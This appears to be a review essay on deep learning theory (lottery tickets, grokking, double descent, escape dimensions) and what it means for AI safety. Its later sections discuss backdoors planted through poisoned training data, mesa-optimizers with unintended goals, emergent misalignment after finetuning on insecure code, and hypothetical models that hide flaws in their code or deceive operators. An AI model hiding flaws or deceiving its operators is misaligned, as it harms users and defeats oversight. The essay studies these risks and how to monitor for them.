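In the experiment, failures fell faster than separate sets would imply but more slowly than independent neurons would. Both counts assume that winning tickets are sufficient, so the slow decline is evidence only against counting every subnetwork as a chance to win. The evidence against sufficiency comes from adding a neuron to a ticket.

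A lottery of single neurons reasonably describes some simple networks. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) describes a task in which at least one neuron must start out pointing into each of four quadrants. If neurons point in random directions, four cover all the quadrants about 9% of the time, and ten about 78% of the time. *Feature Purification* (2020) analyses a theoretical setting where particular neurons have an early advantage in learning each feature. With slightly more neurons than features, every feature almost certainly has such a neuron.

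These claims differ from Frankle and Carbin's, whose tickets are subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin said that a larger network has more potential tickets, but didn't say how much each one helps. This weaker claim is compatible with almost any decline in failures. To test it, someone would have to define a ticket and say how the chance of success depends on the number of tickets. When people do this by counting every subnetwork, the prediction is wrong.

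### Escape dimensions

Martinelli and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Training can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. At a saddle, the loss is also level, but it falls in at least one direction. They call such a direction an escape dimension and argue that adding neurons turns minima into saddles.

Splitting a neuron shows how. Suppose a neuron outputs e^(wx), where x is the input and w is its only adjustable weight, and its target output is 1.54 both when x is 1 and when x is −1. Changing w raises one output and lowers the other, so the best value is w = 0, where both outputs are 1.

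Now replace the neuron with two copies that each contribute half of the output. With both copies at w = 0, nothing has changed. But if one moves to 0.5 and the other to −0.5, the output for either input is

(e^0.5 + e^−0.5) / 2 ≈ 1.13,

which is closer to the target. At 1 and −1, the output is 1.54, as required. The old minimum has become a saddle. Two exactly equal copies would stay together, but training amplifies any small difference between them.

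In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari proved a general version of this for two-layer networks with one output. Splitting a neuron turns each minimum of the smaller network into a set of points with the same loss. Some of these points may still be local minima, but the set almost always includes saddles. Petzka and Sminchisescu extended the result to deeper networks in 2021.

Martinelli and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a three-neuron student that got stuck while learning from a four-neuron teacher. They trained it again from the same starting weights, but with one neuron split into two nearly identical copies. The larger network slowed down near the loss where the smaller one had stopped. The copies then moved apart, and the network learned the task. In another example, splitting a neuron lowered the loss, but the network got stuck at a different minimum.

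The mathematics leaves little doubt that escape dimensions exist, but whether they are the main reason wide networks train well is an empirical question. On that question, the theory is less specific than the literal lottery, because it implies that failures should become rarer as networks get wider but not how quickly.

The closest thing to a quantitative estimate comes from Simsek and colleagues, who in 2021 counted the families of perfect solutions and the families of saddles inherited from smaller networks. For a task that needs four neurons, their formulas give 24 families of solutions and 51 of saddles at width four, and 360 of solutions and 181 of saddles at width five. Yet about a third of five-neuron student networks failed even with a winning ticket. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that these counts don't give the chance of reaching a solution, which also depends on how much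 of the space of starting weights leads to each one.

Splitting a neuron is a good intervention because it adds directions without adding a new random subnetwork. But ordinary wide networks start with random weights rather than copied neurons, so the demonstration doesn't show that they succeed for the same reason. Evci and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a practical network trained with RigL, a method that repeatedly replaces a sparse network's weakest connections with ones that have large gradients. RigL raised the accuracy of a sparse ResNet-50 from about 71% to 74%, and the replacements created more directions in which the loss curves downward. They suggested that these directions speed up training but did not test this.

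A more direct experiment would start with many small networks stuck at local minima. The experimenter could split one neuron into two in half of the networks, and add a neuron with new random weights to each of the others. If large networks succeed because of new lucky draws, the networks given new random weights should do much better. If extra directions in weight space are enough, splitting should work about as well.

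The experimenter should also report the final loss, not only the share of successes. Martinelli and colleagues counted a run as a success only if its loss fell below 10⁻²⁵, so the student stuck at about 10⁻⁴ would count as a failure even though its error might not matter in practice. In another experiment, students imitated a 30-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits. More of the wider students reached the lowest losses, and the rest also had lower losses than their narrower counterparts, an improvement that the share of successes doesn't measure.

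*How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) offers a related account with more precise predictions. Its experiments let the weights change only along random, independent directions and varied the number of directions. The chance of reaching a given loss rose abruptly once this number passed a threshold. The theory derives that threshold from how large the low-loss region appears from the starting point. On this view, a lottery ticket is a specially chosen set of directions.

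Both accounts concern whether training reaches a low loss, not why a large network then does well on new data, so they don't explain double descent or grokking.

### Grokking tickets

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, used lottery tickets to explain the delay in grokking. They trained a small network on 40% of the addition table modulo 67 until it generalized. They then removed the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained the network again. The delay disappeared, and test accuracy rose at about the same time as the original network's training accuracy had. They called the subnetwork a grokking ticket and concluded that the delay is the time a network needs to find a good subnetwork.

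Several controls show that the particular connections matter. Subnetworks chosen before the original network had generalized did not generalize. Three established methods of pruning before training made generalization slower than in the full network, so sparsity alone does not explain the faster generalization. Removing only the connections to neurons that had stopped responding, about 19% of the total, did not speed up generalization either.

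The controls are less decisive against weight-norm accounts of grokking. The researchers scaled down a full network's starting weights to match the ticket's norm, and the network still generalized late. But they did not hold the norm fixed afterwards, so it could have grown back during training.

Like other tickets, a grokking ticket depends on a solution that a full network has already found. The researchers chose its connections from a network that had generalized, so the choice may have supplied much of what the new network needed to learn. By epoch 2,000, weights in the ticket showed the regular, wave-like patterns of the general solution, which the original network still lacked. The experiment shows that the right connections are enough to remove the delay, but not that the original network was searching for them during the delay.

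The researchers also tracked how much the largest weights at each point in training overlapped with the final ticket. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two unrelated sets that each keep 40% of the connections would score about 0.25. The overlap rose along with test accuracy, but it had to reach 1 eventually because the ticket came from the same run.

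In a more informative experiment, the researchers took a network that had memorized its training examples, fixed all its weights, and used an algorithm to learn which connections to keep. The network generalized sooner than with ordinary training. When they applied the same algorithm to random starting weights, the narrower networks failed. So the memorizing network already contained weights that a good choice of connections could turn into a general solution.

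This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that a general circuit forms while memorized answers still hide its effect on test accuracy. The ticket account does more than rename grokking, because it adds that removing connections can be enough to reveal a general solution. But the researchers recognize a good subnetwork by how quickly it generalizes. To explain the delay, they would need to identify a good subnetwork without first training a network until it groks, and show why ordinary training takes so long to find it.

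## What safety work needs from such an explanation

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Some arguments about how training could produce such goals rely on double descent, lottery tickets or grokking. If the reduction behind one of these arguments fails, the argument may fail too, or it may not have needed the reduction.

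### Double descent and the preference for simple solutions

Some safety researchers worry that training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. That goal might differ from the one the developer trained for, and the difference might appear only after release. In *Inductive biases stick around*, a 2019 follow-up to his commentary on double descent, Evan Hubinger argued that this worry remains as models get larger.

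Hubinger was answering the view that inductive biases, the preferences of a training process among solutions that fit the data, will stop mattering as models and datasets grow. Past the interpolation threshold, all networks fit their training data perfectly, yet larger ones do better on new data. He therefore attributed the improvement to the inductive biases of SGD. If those biases roughly favour simplicity, larger networks find simpler solutions. He considers mesa-optimizers simple, compressed strategies, so he expects large networks to remain under pressure to become mesa-optimizers.

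The argument relies on double descent to infer simpler solutions from better test results. One commenter objected that the second descent disappears if developers stop training once validation results stop improving. Hubinger also limited the claim to models with zero training error, which many language models never approach. He added that biases also matter when training is short, because the data have had less influence.

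His broader claim doesn't need double descent. Whenever several solutions fit the data, something else determines which one training finds. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a similar case from a theory of Bayesian inference that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. In that theory, inference approximately favours the solution with the lower value of

nL + λ ln n,

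where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 5, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, inference favours the simple solution, and with 100,000 it favours the accurate one. The switch comes at about 49,000.

If the two solutions differ only in rare situations, the gap in average loss might be 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the switch would happen at about 7 million examples. *You Are What You Eat* argues that many sets of training data could therefore lead to simplistic and dangerous substitutes for human values. SGD is not Bayesian inference, so the numbers only illustrate how a preference for simplicity could outweigh accuracy.

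Explaining double descent by simplicity does not show that simplicity favours mesa-optimizers. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that "simple" can mean smooth or short to describe, and that something can often be one without the other. A square wave, for example, takes few words to describe but is not smooth. The smallest-norm explanation of double descent relies on something like smoothness, while Andrew Gordon Wilson's calculations use file size. Even if large networks find compressible solutions, mesa-optimizers may not be among them. A program can express a search procedure briefly by repeating the same few lines, but a basic network needs separate weights for each repetition.

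### Lottery tickets and unwanted subnetworks

An attacker can tamper with a network's training data to give it a backdoor, which makes it behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In 2021, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued from the lottery ticket idea that if training only picks out subnetworks that exist from the start, the harmful subnetwork must have existed before the attack. Ordinary training would not select against it, since it gives the right answers on ordinary data.

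*Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* explains that this is a problem for safety plans that only try to avoid introducing deception during training. Demski first devised the argument as an objection to this form of the lottery ticket idea because he found the conclusion silly, but he later became less sure that it was.

The argument assumes that training selects existing subnetworks rather than building them. The lottery ticket hypothesis doesn't imply this, since a winning ticket still has to be trained. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that SGD won't necessarily find good subnetworks just because they exist at the start, and the experiments of Martinelli and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network can make a ticket fail. The tampered data may also create the harmful behaviour instead of revealing it. A commenter compared this with brainwashing,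 which can turn an ordinary person into a killer without showing that the person was one all along.

It is also unclear what "contains" means. One commenter remarked that a rock also contains deceptive agents if we can choose which of its parts to read as a computation. John Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made a similar point about networks. He doubted that a network with random weights has a neuron that reliably responds to dogs, because there are far more possible functions than neurons in any network. Researchers can find useful subnetworks in random networks by pruning, but choosing what to prune is itself a form of training. Given enough connections of different strengths between every pair of neurons, someone could produce any circuit of the same size by pruning, even though the original network did nothing useful.

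Wentworth proposed that the tickets are instead the functions in a network's tangent space, which are those it can reach under the linear approximation that Kumar and colleagues later used to describe lazy training. In his picture, SGD discards the functions that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random.

Some readers found this version more worrying. If deceptive functions fit the data as well as others do, a random choice is as likely to pick a deceptive function as any other. One commenter expected deceptive functions to outnumber harmless ones, though nobody has counted either kind. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that linear models of this type usually do somewhat worse than real networks and can't explain feature learning, because each neuron in them keeps computing the same function.

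Grokking is evidence that the tangent-space version doesn't apply generally. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, networks fitted their data while training was lazy, but generalized only after their features had changed. The functions available at the start therefore did not determine what those networks eventually learned, and they probably don't determine what a language model learns either.

The remaining worry, which doesn't involve lottery tickets, is that training data can't separate two behaviours that differ only on inputs the data leave out. To test Demski's stronger claim, an experimenter could give a network a backdoor, find the weights responsible, and then train the same initial network on clean data. If the harmful circuit existed from the start and training only selects among existing circuits, that circuit should grow in the clean run about as much as equally accurate harmless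 circuits.

### Could a harmful goal appear by grokking?

People discussing AI risk on forums have also suggested that a powerful model could grok something dangerous after its training results have settled. An obvious precaution is to stop training before the model overfits. The usual reply is Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's speculation that grokking happens all the time, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small sudden changes. If so, stopping early would not prevent such changes, and the loss curve would not reveal them.

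The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues describes the same possibility, but their evidence from real text is weak. Even if sudden changes are common, it doesn't follow that one of them will produce a harmful goal. In grokking experiments, the solution that appears late does better on new examples of the same task. According to Varma and colleagues, it takes over because it gives the same training answers with smaller weights. A harmful strategy could take over this way only if it performed the training task more efficiently than the model's existing strategy.

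Going by their simulation, a harmful strategy that needed 80% of the norm of a harmless one would end up supplying about two-thirds of the combined output. Nobody knows how to measure the norm of a strategy in a large language model, so developers can't yet check for this condition for danger.

There is better support for the claim that a model can keep changing after its validation curve flattens. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that some properties keep improving after ordinary validation results level off, including resistance to inputs designed to fool the network and performance on data unlike the training data. An unwanted behaviour could also develop on inputs that the validation set lacks.

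### Grokking outside small experiments

Quintin Pope was at first very excited by grokking but came to think of it as a fairly unimportant side effect of how people train networks. He attributed it to moderately bad training, which makes the network memorize at first but includes some weak regularization that eventually corrects this. He presumed that people building a very powerful system would train it well, so he saw little reason to expect results about grokking to apply to such a system.

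In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) support the view that the delay is avoidable. They trained a small, weak model until it did somewhat better than chance on test data, then copied its input embeddings into a larger model, which generalized without a delay. They proved this for an artificial task and observed it in fully connected networks and transformers.

Pope also objected that most grokking experiments compare memorization with a single general rule. For real systems, people want to know which of several general rules a network will learn. A model could learn to write correct code, or to write code that passes whatever tests its users run. Both rules work on new examples, so a rise in test accuracy wouldn't show which one the model had learned.

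Jeffares and van der Schaar also doubt that grokking matters in practice. They note that, as of 2025, attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings had failed.

Grokking is hard even to define for language models. The standard definition compares a network's performance on examples it has trained on many times with its performance on examples it has never seen, but a language model usually trains on most of its text about once. Researchers looking for delayed generalization have had to replace this comparison with another.

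In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a public language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and science). They counted a training sample as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Before testing each checkpoint, they lightly finetuned it to follow instructions.

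The researchers found no grokking across the data as a whole, because the model memorized different samples at different times. They then grouped training samples by when the model memorized them, grouped test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and paired groups with similar content. In the four mathematical pairs they show, test accuracy rose sharply after training loss levelled off, and the delay was longer for material memorized later.

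The leap in accuracy comes partly from how the questions were grouped. If a researcher selects the questions that a model starts to answer correctly at a given step, accuracy on those questions has to rise around that step. The comparison also doesn't include unseen versions of the training samples, so it can't distinguish memorization from ordinary learning. There is stronger evidence that benchmark scores kept improving after the loss on many samples had settled.

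Li and colleagues also looked for a sign of this improvement inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers listed the experts each sample used and measured the distance between two samples by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. This distance fell after memorization, which means that different samples were using more similar sequences of experts. Its correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas, whereas training loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

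These correlations are based on at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. A developer also couldn't apply the method exactly as published during a run, because identifying the memorized samples requires their loss at the end of training. The accompanying mathematical argument assumes lazy training but is meant to explain a change in how the model processes its inputs.

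Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticized this study for finetuning the checkpoints, which makes it unclear whether the pattern comes from pretraining, and for having no validation set. Their own comparison used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They counted a pair as exposed if the shortest phrase containing the contrast appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

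They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. In the 60-million-parameter model, they measured when accuracy on each group reached 80%. The unexposed group reached it 100 to 900 steps later on five kinds of grammatical contrast, depending on the contrast and the random seed, and showed no lag on a sixth. When they divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, they seldom saw lags as long. The gap between the two sentences' log-probabilities, a continuous score, generally rose over the same period, so the improvement was not an artifact of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

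The random groups rule out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. A better control would compare exposed and unexposed phrases made of equally common words. The researchers also searched the text of the whole run, so a phrase first seen at step 1,900 counts as exposed at step 500. As Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge, an unexposed pair can still involve a grammatical rule that the model has seen in other sentences.

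They had also kept only the six of 67 contrasts on which a transition would be visible. The lags on those contrasts are much milder than the delay in Power and colleagues' main experiment. Some kind of delayed generalization does occur in language models, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause as grokking on arithmetic.

### Emergent misalignment as a more efficient solution

The idea that training favours efficient solutions has also helped explain a failure of alignment. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions. They called this spread of bad behaviour from narrow finetuning "emergent misalignment".

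Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why a model would become harmful in general when a narrow habit, such as giving bad medical advice, would fit the same data. They trained the narrow habit by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, then compared this narrow solution with the general one. The general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss on the finetuning data for the same size of change to the model. It was also more stable, because random disturbances raised its loss less.

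This is close to Varma and colleagues' comparison of memorizing and generalizing circuits, though it involves no long delay. Either measurement could have contradicted the account, so the account is testable. The penalty is also a useful intervention because it shows that the model can learn the narrow habit and that ordinary finetuning produces a different result.

The account is weaker on prediction. It came after the discovery, which surveyed experts had failed to anticipate, and it doesn't identify in advance which datasets will cause the problem. Varma and colleagues' theory predicted a threshold in the amount of data, and a similar prediction would be a good test of this account. For instance, if examples of good behaviour on other subjects make the general solution less efficient, finetuning should switch to the narrow one at some proportion of such examples. Researchers could estimate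 that proportion from the losses and check it on a new dataset.

### What a safety decision requires

A developer has to decide whether to start a training run, whether to continue it and whether to release the result. The first decision concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so an explanation must yield a prediction before training, with a stated margin of error. The claim that a behaviour "may appear late" is too vague for planning, but if the explanation predicts that it will appear between steps 120,000 and 150,000 in nine runs out of ten, the developer knows when to test most often.

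The explanation must also hold for large models trained by current methods. This excludes many results about grokking, which come from small networks that see the same few thousand examples repeatedly. An explanation tested only on such networks may also hold for large models, but a developer would not know whether it does.

Even a correct prediction may leave a developer no option but to cancel the training run. To be more useful, the explanation has to identify something the developer can change, such as the training data, or monitor, such as a part of the network that forms before the behaviour does. It helps if the monitored quantity takes little compute to measure on every checkpoint.

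Finally, the developer needs to know when the explanation fails. Howe built models to try to break his rule for forecasting induction, and that is how he discovered that it gave false alarms. It's more important to search for cases in which the behaviour appears without a warning, because a missed alarm could lead to the release of a dangerous model, whereas a false alarm wastes time.

No explanation of double descent, grokking, lottery tickets or emergent abilities meets all four requirements. The method for carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones is probably the closest that deep learning theory has come. It works on realistic models, and engineers can use it before training to choose the learning rate. But it only helps training go well and doesn't predict what the model will do.

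### An example: a dangerous behaviour late in training

Suppose a developer plans a run of 200,000 steps and worries that the model might start hiding flaws in the code it writes. At step 100,000, the developer tests it 300 times for hidden flaws and finds none. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of this result. Even a rate below 1% could matter, because users may ask a released model for code millions of times. The developer also wants to know whether the behaviour could become common in the second half of the run.

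The table shows what each kind of reduction would contribute.

| Kind of reduction | What the developer could do with it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Nothing new | The name may suggest a cause that nobody has tested |
| Dissolution | Track a continuous score and extrapolate it | The behaviour may have no partial form to score |
| Unification | Measure a related phenomenon and use it to predict this one | The two may have different causes in large models |
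| Mechanism | Look for the responsible parts at every checkpoint and try to remove them | The model may produce the behaviour with other parts |

Telling the developer that the model might "grok deception" only gives the original worry a name. A dissolution would be more helpful. Suppose hiding a flaw takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. As with a ten-token answer, a model that gets each step right half the time would probably never complete all ten in 300 tests. By testing the steps separately, the developer could see the model improving before the whole behaviour became common. This works only if someone knows what the steps are and the model attempts them during tests.

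A unification would let the developer try to borrow a formula from grokking. Liu and colleagues argue that the delay depends on how long weight decay takes to shrink the weights to a favourable norm, but that norm is unknown until a network has generalized. If the starting norm could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4 times the favourable one, the predicted delay ranges from about 14,000 to 46,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1.

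That range would still be useful if the formula applied, but most language models use some form of layer normalization, which nearly eliminated the norm's effect in small transformers. The delay can also depend on more than the norm. In the simple learner that Gning and Dohmatob analyze, it depends on the starting weights, the strength of the useful signal, the regularization and the number of examples relative to the number of features. The developer doesn't know how strong the signal for hiding flaws is. In March 2026, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* still described the length of the delay as unexplained and proposed its own theory, so there was no settled formula even for small networks.

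A mechanism would help most. The developer could train a separate model to hide flaws, delete its parts one at a time to find those responsible, and look for similar parts in the main model's checkpoints. If those parts were growing while the behaviour was still rare, the developer could pause the run or change the data. Nanda and colleagues devised measures that work this way for modular addition. But networks can learn to add by either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and a monitor built for one might miss the other. Likewise, a model trained to hide flaws may hide them differently from one that learns to do so on its own.

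Until someone has such a mechanism, it makes sense for developers to test many checkpoints up to the end of the run, including on unusual inputs, and to use continuous scores where possible. They should not treat a flat loss curve as evidence that nothing new will appear. This advice would be sound even if grokking never occurred in large models.

### The case for basic theory

Some researchers think safety will eventually require a general theory of deep learning. Davies and colleagues distinguish transparent systems from well-understood ones. A system is transparent if people can find out what process led to an output, and well understood if they have a theory of why it works and how it changes with size, data and training time. Interpretability tools are meant to make systems transparent. A theory could help developers predict when a model will acquire an ability.

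Davies and colleagues give two examples. A developer might want a system that can do a particular piece of engineering but can't model human beings. Another might train a system to earn its operator's short-term approval, and would want to know beforehand whether it will start to deceive the operator once it can. They argue that people may need to be certain a model is safe before scaling it beyond their control, in which case testing the finished model would be too late.

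They also concede that a better science of deep learning could speed up the development of dangerous abilities, which they call a major drawback. They tentatively reply that people can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better, but that making it safe is harder and will likely require a theory. Advances in theory would therefore help safety somewhat more than capabilities. They describe this argument as speculative.

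The first half of the reply has held up well, since developers have kept making models more capable largely by trial and error. The second half is harder to judge. Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory to bring faster training and better performance for the same computing power, as well as safety benefits. In a small example, the work on transferring embeddings used an insight into grokking to speed up training. Whether theory helps safety more than capabilities probably depends on which results researchers pursue.

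Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning would help safety partly by making AI easier to regulate. They expect that governments will need to regulate powerful AI in some form, and argue that it is hard to regulate a technology "that we cannot clearly describe". A theory could identify the variables that matter, much as engineers describe a boiler by its pressure and temperature. They also think it could support mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while comparing their learning mechanics to physics.

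They are optimistic because researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, and can repeat an experiment with one setting changed. Training is still hard to explain because its parts interact in complicated ways. But this access is a good reason to expect progress, and researchers have already made some with the theories of linear regression and very wide networks.

Safety decisions need to account for rare dangerous behaviour, but learning mechanics mainly aims to predict averages, such as a model's overall loss, and puts less weight on worst-case guarantees. If a model behaves dangerously in one output out of 10,000, and this raises its loss on those outputs by 1, its average loss rises by only 0.0001. A theory could therefore predict the loss curve very accurately and miss the behaviour. To inform safety decisions, it would have to predict how a model behaves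 on particular kinds of input, including kinds that are rare in its training data.
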